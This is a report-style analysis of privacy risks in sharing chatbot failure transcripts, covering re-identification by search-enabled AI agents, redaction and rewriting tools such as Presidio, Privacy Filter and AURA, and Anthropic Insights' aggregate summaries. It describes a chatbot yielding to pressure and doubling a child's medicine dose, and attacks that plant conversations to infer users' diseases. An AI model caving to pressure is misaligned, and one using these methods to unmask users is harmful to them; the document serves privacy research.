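A leaked transcript can reveal the user's identity, one of the user's traits, or information about someone else who appears in it. Each of these risks needs a different kind of protection.

Naming the user does the most damage because it ties everything else in the transcript to a known person. Ko and colleagues point out that once they could link a name to an AOL search history, its searches about illness, debt or family trouble became details of that person's life. A wrong name can also cause harm. When Wen and Li's search results included the right person but the agent failed to identify them, it usually named someone else. If an attacker publishes that name, a stranger gets blamed for something the user confessed.

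A chat log can reveal a user's traits without including their name. An advertiser who sees only an account number can still use a guess that its owner is a young woman in Lagos, whether or not the guess is right. In transcripts with no account numbers, an inferred trait does less harm by itself, but it narrows down who the user might be. Removing names does little to prevent this, and removing every trait a user states would also do little, because the model inferred traits in the donated histories from topics, language and style.

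The third parties in a chat, such as patients, spouses and colleagues, have usually not agreed to anything. Mollaeefar and colleagues found 1,492 instances of private names, but they did not count users' own names separately from other people's. A count of names would also miss people like the boy in Quill's conversation, whom she describes without naming. Anyone who identifies her as the pharmacist in Skelby can probably identify him too, from his age and his disease. A user's consent to share a transcript therefore covers only some of the people in it, and a filter must protect the user partly to protect everyone she mentions.

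### How far the results carry over

Scientists with publications are easy to identify. Their names and employers are on the web, along with descriptions of their research that they wrote in the same vocabulary they use when they talk about it. Wen and Li measured this effect with 822 invented interviews. They based these on the public biographies of real people who had answered questions on Reddit, so this time they knew the right answers. Averaged across 15 set-ups of various models, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Actors' credits are also public, but many other cast members share each one.

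The best agents identified 47% to 48% of the 822 people, but everyone in this test had a public web page, so the result is weak evidence about the general population. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people with their search tools switched off, using what they had learned in training. Keeping a transcript on a computer without internet access would therefore not fully prevent a model on that computer from recognising the user.

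An interview also gives an attacker more information than most chats. The interviewer starts by asking people what they do, then asks follow-up questions that draw out details they might not have offered. The invented interviews, which are similar in length to the real ones, contain about 800 words from the interviewee. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) examined 172,509 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* The median conversation contained 45 words from the user.

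Even so, someone who has other chats by the same person can identify who wrote a short one. Pham and colleagues tested whether a company could link an anonymous conversation to a user's earlier ones. With the software set to mistake 10% of unknown users for known ones, it correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. For people using AI coding agents, the share was 50% to 75%, though that test had only about 30 known users, and they had more conversations each. A match leads to an account and not directly to a name, but the company may well know who owns the account. Deleting the account number from a transcript therefore hides the user less well from the company's own staff than from outsiders.

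There is less direct evidence about identifying people from chat logs. Ko and colleagues report that agents traced some profiles to specific people in a test that combined redacted interviews and anonymised chat logs. This shows that it can happen, but not how often it would happen in a random sample of chats.

Most of these attacks also assume a stranger with a search engine. Ewan Tulloch, the harbour pilot who takes lithium, may be safe from a stranger because no web page lists pilots by their medication, but a colleague who already knows about the lithium could recognise him without searching. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on WildChat conversations and medical texts. They found that an attacker who knew three facts about someone could often still learn more from records that software had cleaned. The 3.4% figure from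 the Anthropic interviews does not include this risk.

### Are failure reports riskier than other chats?

None of these studies used failure reports, so the answer has to come from how such reports differ from ordinary chats.

Many records of AI failures are long, because failures that build up over many turns, like Allan Brooks's delusional conversations, make sense only with most of the transcript attached. Mollaeefar and colleagues found private information in 20% of the conversations in which the user had written more than about 15,000 characters, compared with 8.1% overall. Much of that gap may reflect the amount of text, since a longer conversation gives the user more chances to disclose something and the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The reason makes no difference to the user, because the whole transcript is shared at once.

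More text also makes matching easier. Lermen and colleagues ran another test on Reddit users who discussed films. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts to 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both.

In the long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may relax as they go on, and that a problem may require more detail as they get closer to solving it. Many of the failures that Sheahan found at OpenAI also became visible only in later turns, so an engineer who removed the end of a long conversation to protect the user would often remove the failure too.

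Distress increases the harm if someone identifies a user, though it doesn't necessarily make the user easier to identify. It also affects which chats reach a reviewer, since Sheahan's method looks for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Developers that search for failures this way will collect a disproportionate number of the conversations people would least like a stranger to read.

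An unusual situation is more likely to confuse a model, and it fits fewer people. But an unusual detail leads to a name only if someone can match it to something they know or can find. A scientist's niche research topic appears in a published paper. A child's rare disease usually isn't mentioned anywhere public unless the family has written about it or raised money online. A web search may therefore fail to identify the child, even though a neighbour could recognise them at once.

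Many failures, by contrast, involve nothing personal. A report of Thai characters in an English answer, or of a calculator presented as a web search, can be a few lines long and could come from anyone. Such reports are probably safer to share than the average chat, and a developer that treated every failure report as sensitive would restrict them unnecessarily.

The risk of re-identification probably varies more among failure reports than among ordinary chats, and engineers probably often can't diagnose the risky ones from an excerpt. If so, an average re-identification rate is a poor guide to the risk of any single report. A stranger with a search engine could do little with Quill's short, calm transcript, but a parent at the boy's nursery might need only his age and the name of his disease to identify him.

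## What is lost when a transcript is redacted or rewritten?

Neighbours could recognise Marta Quill and the boy from her conversation about his medicine even if her name were removed. Before a developer shows the conversation to an engineer or an outside researcher, it can blank out a few words, have a model rewrite every sentence, or do something in between. Heavier editing usually hides people better but is more likely to change whatever made the chatbot fail.

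### Labels, substitutes and rewriting

Replacing names with labels takes less computing than any other treatment. Software searches the text for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address, and for words that a small trained model recognises as people, places or organisations. It replaces each one with its category, so "Marta Quill from Skelby" becomes "[NAME] from [PLACE]". Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that researchers often use as a baseline, works this way and takes a few hundredths of a second per prompt. It misses identifying facts that don't look like names or numbers, such as the fact that someone runs the only pharmacy in town.

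Substitution replaces the same kinds of detail with invented ones, which must stay consistent throughout the transcript. If Marta Quill becomes Helen Marsh in the first message, she must still be Helen Marsh in the twentieth, and an email address containing her name must change to match. The software can do this by keeping a table of originals and substitutes. Anyone with the table can restore the original details, so the developer must guard it as carefully as the original transcript.

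Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026), in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, compared deletion with substitution on customer-service chats that contained made-up customer details. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about 50 conversations before and after the details were removed or replaced. On questions that depended on a name, username or email address, the answers matched 26% of the time after a method that deletes risky words, and 96% of the time after an open model put in substitutes. However, the researchers changed the substitutes back to the originals before scoring the answers. The 96% therefore applies to a company that holds the table matching substitutes to originals, while an outside researcher without the table would get a fluent answer containing the substitute name.

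The most thorough method uses one language model to rewrite identifying passages in more general terms and a second to test whether the user's age, job, home town and other personal details can still be inferred from the new text. The first model then uses those inferences to find and generalize the wording that revealed the details. This repeats until the second model can infer nothing more or the software reaches its limit of rounds. "Pharmacist in Skelby" may become "someone who works in health care".

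### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the labelling model that reportedly cleans ChatGPT prompts before contractors read them. OpenAI itself uses a version with extra training. The public version is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can clean its text without sending it anywhere.

According to OpenAI's model card (2026), the model uses the words on both sides of each token to assign it one of 33 tags. One tag means "nothing private". The other 32 combine eight categories of private detail with four positions, which mark whether the token begins, continues, ends or makes up the whole of the detail. The software then picks the best sequence of tags for the whole text, which makes it less likely to hide only half of a phone number.

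The eight categories are private people's names (including usernames), addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. They don't include jobs, employers, illnesses or medicines, and OpenAI says the model often keeps context that is not strongly tied to a person. The model would probably remove Ewan Tulloch's name from his message but leave in that he is a harbour pilot and takes lithium, so a colleague could still recognise him.

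OpenAI reports that the filter found 98% of the private details in a benchmark of invented texts, and that 94% of what it marked was correct. If it missed 2% of details, each independently, a conversation with ten of them would have about an 18% chance of leaking at least one. Real conversations may be harder to filter. On one specialised benchmark, the filter's combined score for finding details and avoiding false alarms was only 54%, and rose to 96% after OpenAI trained it further on similar text.

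OpenAI's filter tends to miss uncommon names, initials, regional naming customs and passwords in unfamiliar formats, and it may do worse in languages other than English. It can also remove too much, including public organisations, places and harmless strings of code that resemble passwords. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter replaces a product's launch date in an email, 18 September 2026, with [PRIVATE_DATE]. If a chatbot had misread that date, nobody could tell from the redacted version. OpenAI advises extra caution with medical and legal text, where a missed name and a needless deletion can both do harm, and says the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

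### AURA and the 53 transcripts

Labels leave many clues that an AI agent with web search can use to identify the speaker. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a rewriting system meant to remove them. An agent first tries to identify the speaker from the original transcript. A model then uses the clues that helped to list what to hide, such as the speaker's research area or software, and adds these to a standing list of eight traits, including age, sex, occupation and education.

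AURA then rewrites the transcript for up to five rounds, until an attacking model can no longer infer anything on the list. It uses this rewrite mainly to find the risky passages. It compares the rewrite with the original, blanks out only the passages that changed, and has a model fill the blanks in four different ways. Further checks estimate what an attacker could still infer from each version, how many details remain too specific, and how much useful content was lost. AURA discards versions that are too specific, unless all of them are, and picks the most private version left, considering useful content only to break ties.

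The researchers tested AURA and several other treatments on 53 of the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in 2025. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers. The middle column shows the range from the least to the most successful model.

| Treatment | Still identifiable, out of 53 | Measured content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
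| One rewrite, brief instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier self-testing rewriter, eight traits | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, same eight traits and same model | 8 to 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list adapted to each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 100 | 3 to 13 | 55.2% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

When both used the same list of eight traits, AURA protected people about as well as the earlier rewriter. Most of its gain in privacy came from identifying which details to hide in each transcript. To identify those details, however, a developer would have to send an agent to search the web for its own users.

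Differentially private rewriting replaces words partly at random, and ε sets how strongly the original word influences its replacement. At ε = 10, the attackers identified nobody because there was hardly anything left to read. At ε = 100, the rewritten text kept less content than adaptive AURA's, and two of the three attackers identified more people from it. The mathematical guarantee covers each word separately, so it offers weak protection when the overall subject of a long interview can identify the person interviewed.

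The content score needs careful reading because it counts pairs of facts rather than single facts. Human experts drew up 13 codes for how people use AI, such as checking its output or working around its mistakes, and marked 732 facts in the transcripts that fitted them. A model extracted another 340 facts about the speakers, such as their occupations. Li and colleagues paired each fact about a speaker with every coded fact from the same transcript, making 4,758 pairs. A pair counts as kept only if a judging model can recover both facts from the treated text. If a transcript keeps three of its four facts about the speaker and all ten coded facts, it keeps 30 of 40 pairs, or 75%.

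Nearly all the facts AURA lost were about the speaker. Its adaptive versions kept 96% to 98% of the coded facts, about as many as Presidio, but only 70% to 75% of the facts about the speaker. These results are encouraging for failures that have nothing to do with the user. But if the chatbot deferred to Quill because she is a pharmacist, the missing facts might include the cause.

Rewriting can also make a transcript false. Human raters reached a verdict on 122 of AURA's rewritten passages and found that 16 of them (13%) introduced false information. In one, a person near the end of a doctorate became someone who had recently finished a research project. Rewriting with the brief instruction introduced false information in half of a small sample of 16 passages. Readers can see where a label has replaced information, but they may not notice an error in a fluent rewrite.

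The 53 transcripts are a deliberately difficult sample. The researchers ran an attack on all 1,250 interviews and kept only those where it had found a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. If none of the other interviews became identifiable, the 40 that one attacker identified after Presidio's redaction would be 3.2% of the whole collection, and AURA's worst result of seven would be about 0.6%. AURA would probably also keep more of an ordinary transcript, since there would be less to hide. The sample is too small to show small differences reliably, and even a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%. No participant confirmed an identification.

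### Tools compared on invented Americans

Developers often judge privacy tools by the share of identifying details they remove. This can be misleading, because a tool could remove every mention of gender and of living in California, leave dates of birth in place, and still score decently. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how many people someone could identify from the text that 12 tools left behind.

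The benchmark uses generated texts about invented people whose combinations of traits came from US census records. A model then inferred what it could from each cleaned text. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough traits that probably fewer than five people in the United States share them. Like the AURA test, the benchmark over-represents people who are easy to single out, so its re-identification rates are much higher than they would be for typical chats.

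The re-identification risk was 44% when details appeared in their standard form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. Performance dropped most on the unusual forms for tools that search for names and patterns, while language models did better. When a text only implied a trait, most tools did little to reduce the risk. Name-finding tools also often performed poorly in Spanish and Chinese, while language models generally worked well in both.

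Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk most, but often by removing more than necessary. GPT-4.1, using a redaction prompt that Anthropic had published, was more precise. Rewriting with an attacking model worked very well when Krčo and colleagues specified exactly which traits to hide, and less well when they used a generic list. This fits AURA's results. It is a problem for anyone cleaning failure reports, because the identifying detail may be one that nobody thought to list.

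### When the treatment removes the failure

Sometimes the detail that identifies a person also causes the model to fail. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings. When they asked a model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". The string was a Reddit username. It had probably been common in the text that OpenAI used to choose the model's tokens, but so rare in the training text that the model never learned to process it. OpenAI's later models split the name into ordinary fragments and don't have this fault. If Privacy Filter, which treats usernames as private names, had redacted the original report, readers would have seen a model answer "distribute" when asked to repeat [PRIVATE_PERSON], without the string that caused the failure.

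In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements about him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and fixed the problem with his name within days. If a report of the failure had replaced the name with [NAME], an engineer reading it would not have known which name to test. An invented name would have been worse, because the engineer could have tested it, seen ChatGPT write it normally, and closed the report.

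Names can also change a reply in less obvious ways. In an OpenAI study published in October 2024, users called Jessica and William asked ChatGPT for "ECE" project ideas, and it suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William. OpenAI found a harmful stereotype in fewer than 1% of the cases where a name changed the answer. Replacing the name with a label would hide why the replies differed, and an invented name would preserve the cause only if the new name suggested the same gender, and perhaps the same ethnicity, as the original.

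Even spelling can affect the medical advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typos or extra spaces, made the language more hesitant or more dramatic, and changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. The models they tested became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home.

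A privacy rewriter may remove these triggers. AURA's instructions to its model include changing "my husband" to "my partner", and sex is on its standing list of traits to hide. Raters also found about a third of AURA's rewritten passages easier to read than the originals. Such tidying makes a transcript a poor record of a failure that depended on untidy writing.

Redacting or rewriting a transcript can also add errors. In one technical prompt, Presidio mistook part of the Python expression "io.BytesIO" for a web address and replaced it with a label, which broke the code. If this happened in a chatbot's reply, an engineer might blame the model. That would be an easy mistake, because one of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025 did produce occasional syntax errors.

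### Quill's transcript after treatment

Quill asked about a four-year-old who weighs 16 kilograms, and the chatbot finally agreed to 160 milligrams twice a day, double the right dose. The table shows how different privacy treatments would change that record. The examples are invented, and results from real software would vary.

| Treatment | What remains of her question | What a reader can no longer tell |
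|---|---|---|
| Labels for names and places | [NAME] runs the only pharmacy in [PLACE]; the boy's age, weight and disease remain | Very little about the failure |
| Labels for health details too | A pharmacist asks about a boy of [AGE] who weighs [WEIGHT] and has [CONDITION] | Whether the final dose is wrong |
| Invented names and places | Helen Marsh runs the only pharmacy in Oakby; the boy's details remain | Very little about the failure |
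| Invented numbers too | The boy is nine and weighs 32 kilograms | That anything went wrong |
| General rewriting | A health worker asks about medicine for a young child with a long-term illness | Whether the dose is wrong, and whether her job or the rare disease mattered |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | Unconnected words | Almost everything |

Changing only the names and places keeps the record of the failure intact but does little to hide Quill or the boy from neighbours. Removing "only" before "pharmacy" would help hide her without losing anything about the failure.

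The invented numbers are the most misleading. The right dose for the boy is 80 milligrams, or 5 milligrams per kilogram. If the software changes his weight to 32 kilograms and the dose rises in proportion, he should have 160 milligrams twice a day, so the chatbot's dangerous answer becomes correct. If the software changes the doses as well, the hospital's figure may no longer be twice the chatbot's first answer, and it no longer makes sense to explain that figure as the total for the day. This could easily happen with the method of Albanese and colleagues, who told their model to replace every number with a realistic alternative, one message at a time.

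Rewriting a transcript in general terms would probably preserve the outline of the argument, for example that the user objected three times and the chatbot then gave in. That may be enough for someone counting how often chatbots yield to pressure. But the rewriter may also soften the objections, and an engineer replaying the conversation would then be testing the chatbot against milder objections than the user made.

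### An exception in multi-agent systems

Redaction did almost no harm in one study of systems where several AI agents work on a task together. When such a system produces a bad answer, an auditor wants to know which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it picks. This leaves patterns in the text that an auditor with the keys can later look for.

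Across nine arrangements of four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The results hardly changed after software replaced names, email addresses and other personal details with labels, apart from a small drop in two of the six-agent arrangements.

The method still works after redaction because the signal is spread across all the words, so removing a few makes little difference. The evidence of an ordinary failure isn't spread out this way, so redaction can remove it. Rewriting damaged the signal more than redaction did. Translating the text into Chinese and back cut accuracy by more than five percentage points.

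Without the planted signal, removing the wrong labels made it much harder to identify the agent at fault. Nian and colleagues gave a small open model the logs of failed tasks and asked it which agent was to blame. Depending on the method, it was right 35% to 54% of the time when the log named the agents, and 0% to 4% of the time when every agent was called "Agent". With the planted signal, accuracy on the logs without names rose to between 21% and 25%.

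Much of that collapse was avoidable. A model can hardly identify which agent caused a failure when all the agents have the same name. Calling them Agent A, Agent B and Agent C would presumably have kept them distinct, and the names of software agents aren't usually personal information anyway. Similarly, in a chat between a patient, a relative and a chatbot, giving each person a consistent invented name would preserve who said what.

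### Do privacy and usefulness exclude each other?

Grötzner and Tippe argue in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026) that in some technical text there is no good compromise. They built a system that cleans a user's prompt before it goes to an outside AI company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro does the cleaning, following written rules based on European data protection law and German trade secret law. Human reviewers compared the answers to 127 cleaned prompts with the answers to the originals.

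The answers became much worse for 18% of the prompts and somewhat less precise for another 15%. Presidio did worse overall, with 22% and 20%. But on 25 invented prompts containing many personal and business details, the new system caused severe losses in 28% of cases, compared with 16% for Presidio.

For example, in one of these prompts, a user cannot activate a photo-editing program and gives its name, the licence key and an error code. The cleaning model removes the key and invents a new name for the program, but keeps the error code. The code is specific to the original program, so the AI company's model can give only generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe call this the "semantic coupling limit" and conclude that strong privacy and high usefulness are "mutually exclusive" in such cases.

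The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If thousands of people use the program, its name and a standard error code identify nobody, so only the licence key had to be removed. The system changed the name because its rules classed it as confidential business information. Grötzner and Tippe describe this as an error of prioritisation and suggest letting users exempt error codes or approve risky changes. Either option would improve the answer with little loss of privacy for the user.

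A real conflict arises when the same detail both identifies someone and determines the right answer. Examples include an error code from a program that only one hospital uses and Tulloch's question about the tides at Norhaven. Another prompt in the study was a request for career advice about a specific published paper on a niche topic, and the cleaning model left the details in because the question made no sense without them. For text like this, the claim is right if everyone has to see the same version, but it doesn't cover letting a few people see more.

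### Nobody has measured whether failures survive

The studies of redaction mostly measure whether facts remain in the text, not whether the redacted transcript would still reproduce the failure. A transcript could keep 97% of its coded facts and no longer reproduce the failure because the username that triggered it was removed. If the failure depended only on the user objecting three times, a transcript could lose half its content and still make the model fail every time.

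No published study appears to have redacted or rewritten transcripts of known failures, then replayed the original and altered versions to see whether the failures recur. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, but did not test this. Grötzner and Tippe came closest by comparing a model's answers to original and cleaned prompts. However, they started with ordinary requests and looked for answers that had got worse. Their results suggest that cleaning a prompt can make a good answer worse. If so, an engineer who replays a cleaned transcript and gets a bad answer can't be sure it is the failure the user reported.

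A developer with the originals could run the missing experiment with fairly little compute. It would replay each original and its labelled, substituted and rewritten versions many times, and measure how often the failure occurs in each. If a failure occurs in 30% of replays of the original, about 120 replays of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. The developer could publish the failure rates for each version without releasing any conversations.

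## What is lost when conversations are reduced to summaries and counts?

A developer can share descriptions and counts of groups of conversations instead of transcripts, and so avoid deciding which words in Marta Quill's transcript are safe to share. Anthropic does this with Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built similar systems, but Anthropic has published enough about its own for outsiders to test a copy.

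### How Anthropic Insights works

A researcher first writes questions about the conversations. Examples in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) include "what task is the user working on?" and "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" A Claude model then reads a sample of conversations and answers every question about each one. For Quill's conversation, it might answer the first question with "The user asked how much of a medicine to give a child with a rare disease." The original prompt, published in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), limits such answers to two sentences and forbids names, places and other proper nouns. The answer therefore leaves out Quill's name and town.

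Software counts the answers to questions with fixed options, such as yes and no. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for answers with similar meanings, and sorts the answers into groups. Each conversation goes into only one group per question. The system then drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum prevents one person who asked the same thing 200 times from forming a group alone.

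A larger Claude model writes a short title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group. It works from a sample of the answers and has no access to the conversations. It also gets similar answers from outside the group, so it can describe what sets the group apart. Another model scores each description for privacy, from 1 (could identify a person or a very small group) to 5 (could identify nobody), and the system removes any that score 1 or 2. Anthropic's staff also read every description before the company gives the results to outside researchers.

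Quill's conversation would probably be grouped with hundreds of others under a title like "Advise on children's medicine doses". That would hide her and the boy well, but it would also hide the chatbot's mistake. To learn that the chatbot gave in, a researcher would have to decide, before seeing any results, to ask whether it changed its answer under pressure. Even then, the count would also include conversations in which the chatbot was right to admit an error.

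### The 2024 tests

Anthropic's published accuracy figures for Clio date from the tool's launch. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages, and checked whether Clio could recover the topics. Clio assigned 94% of the conversations to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also made the synthetic conversations worse.

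People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of the grouping, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in the group where the software had put them.

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran the scoring model on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. On a separate test of 1,237 examples, the scoring model was right 98% of the time.

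The accuracy tests measured how well Clio identifies topics. They are good evidence that it can tell a question about taxes from one about recipes, but not that it can judge whether an answer is correct.

### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude users. A Stanford lab studied how people work with Claude and where the work breaks down. An Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save.

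The researchers saw none of the conversations. Their agreements let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and anything that could help people break its usage policies. Anthropic had no other say in the findings, and the researchers could publish results that embarrassed it. However, Anthropic decided which groups to share, and it redacted or removed a few.

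| Partner | Sample | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only the groups built from open-ended answers, and Oxford's figure also leaves out one question whose results Anthropic withheld completely. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse, but not the details of how users got around its safeguards. Withholding those details is a sensible precaution, but an outside researcher would need them to explain why the safeguards failed.

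The Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the most relevant to diagnosing failures because four of its 17 questions were about "friction" between the user and Claude. It found friction in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations, and users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those. Much of the friction was productive, for instance when it led a user to clarify a request. A developer could use these results to decide which kinds of work to examine first. However, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use data about groups to analyse individual findings closely or study how a conversation unfolded.

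The Oxford lab's early results have a similar limit. They show a link between Claude refusing or disagreeing and users pushing back, but each label covers a whole conversation, so the link doesn't show which came first. In Quill's case, the user objected and the chatbot then gave way. Someone who needed to know the order would have to ask a separate question about it.

### Could anyone identify a user from the groups?

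Anthropic gave the groups to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify someone. It also gave them a threat model, a document that sets out which harms the system must prevent and what an attacker can be expected to know. The current version, which draws partly on draft European guidelines on anonymisation, lists four harms:

- linking a particular person to their use of Claude
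- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to its unpublished plans or activities

The attacker in this document knows how the tool works and has everything Anthropic published about the studies. They can also use the open web, news archives, social media, public records, public collections of chats and their own conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the Imperial team $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if needed.

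The team identified no users, but it linked one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept phrases distinctive to that project. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link exposed none of them. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and to keep distinctive phrases out of the descriptions. Both changes would make failures harder to diagnose. For example, if Claude kept failing with one tool, the tool's name would be the most useful fact in the description.

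Even with a minimum group size, readers can sometimes infer information about smaller groups. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats such an inference as harmful only if it leads to one of the four listed harms.

The Imperial test also assumed that an attacker only reads what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic did consider attackers who plant conversations to influence the groups, but judged this far too difficult to be worth the effort, because the attacker would not know the study's dates or questions in advance and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and several reviews. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues against this judgment on the grounds that outside researchers and their acquaintances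 may know how a study is designed, and that people already run large numbers of automated accounts.

They tested such an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, the most successful version against Claude models identified the person's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts alone. In another test, the attacker knew five symptoms and named a disease only when certain. These answers were always right. The attack exposed 26% of people among 1,000 chats, but 2% among 100,000.

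The pilot used even larger samples, so the risk to any one user was probably lower still. More worryingly, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* criticises Clio's protections as hard to audit and offers an alternative with a mathematical guarantee.

### When descriptions quote users

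A few real examples would make group descriptions easier to interpret. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested how much private information such examples leak. He generated 3,000 single-message conversations on 24 topics and planted invented identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting some of its members. The descriptions repeated at least one planted identifier in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any (96.2%).

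The risk to any one user was much smaller, because each description quoted only a few people. Of the 1,835 planted identifiers, 51 (2.8%) leaked.

Mehta then dropped every group with fewer than 25 conversations and blanked out anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. Nothing leaked, which was almost guaranteed because the filter included patterns written to match the strings he had planted.

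The defences also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 missing groups had contained only about 7% of the planted identifiers, and presumably about 7% of the conversations. A minimum group size therefore does little harm to research on what most people do with a chatbot, but it does much more harm to research on unusual failures, because those are likely to be in the small groups.

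The 96.2% figure can't be applied to Anthropic Insights, which works differently. Mehta's software grouped conversations by the words they contained and copied text into the descriptions. In Anthropic's system, one model paraphrases each conversation without names, and another writes the description from the paraphrases, so an email address would reach the description only if both models repeated it. Mehta's result is better read as a reason not to add quotations to make the groups more informative.

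### How the groups can mislead

In its guidance for partners on interpreting the groups, much of which concerns failures, Anthropic warns against questions that force an answer. If a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, Claude will find one in every conversation, and may conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", every ordinary conversation will end up in a group that describes a problem. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first select suspicious conversations with a separate classifier.

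The titles and descriptions also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic prompts the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically and to slightly prefer groups that clearly show it, which helps safety staff but makes minor problems sound serious. The model can describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". By that standard, the chatbot's first reply to Quill, which gave the right dose, might count as a fault. A description may also reflect the most worrying conversations in a group rather than the typical ones.

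When Anthropic published accuracy figures for the tool, nobody had validated the tool's judgements about how a model behaved or how a user felt. The company says that researchers should not cite those figures in support of groups based on such judgements. Many of the questions that someone diagnosing failures would want to ask depend on these judgements, including whether Claude gave in, misled the user or ignored an instruction.

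The size of a group is a poor guide to how common something is. One topic can split into several groups if Claude words its answers differently, and a small group may contain several unrelated behaviours. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish separately, so a rare failure might appear only within a larger group whose title doesn't mention it. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends using questions with fixed answers for counting, and open-ended groups for learning what each category contains.

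Finally, each conversation gets one description even if it covers several topics. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one. If someone asks about a holiday and then gets dangerous advice about a medicine, the conversation may count only as travel planning. Long conversations are probably the most likely to lose information this way.

### Why mistakes are hard to catch

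A badly worded question produces groups that look just as orderly as those from a good one. A researcher with the transcripts could read a few dozen conversations from each group to check whether its description fits. The pilot's partners could not do this, and Anthropic says its own staff don't see the underlying conversations either when they use the tool for research.

Anthropic's researchers compensate by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The partners could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, so they could compare the model's answers with the text.

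Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels agreed only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the questions until the model's labels matched theirs on every conversation. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, and this score is weaker evidence because the researchers had used the same ten conversations to improve the wording.

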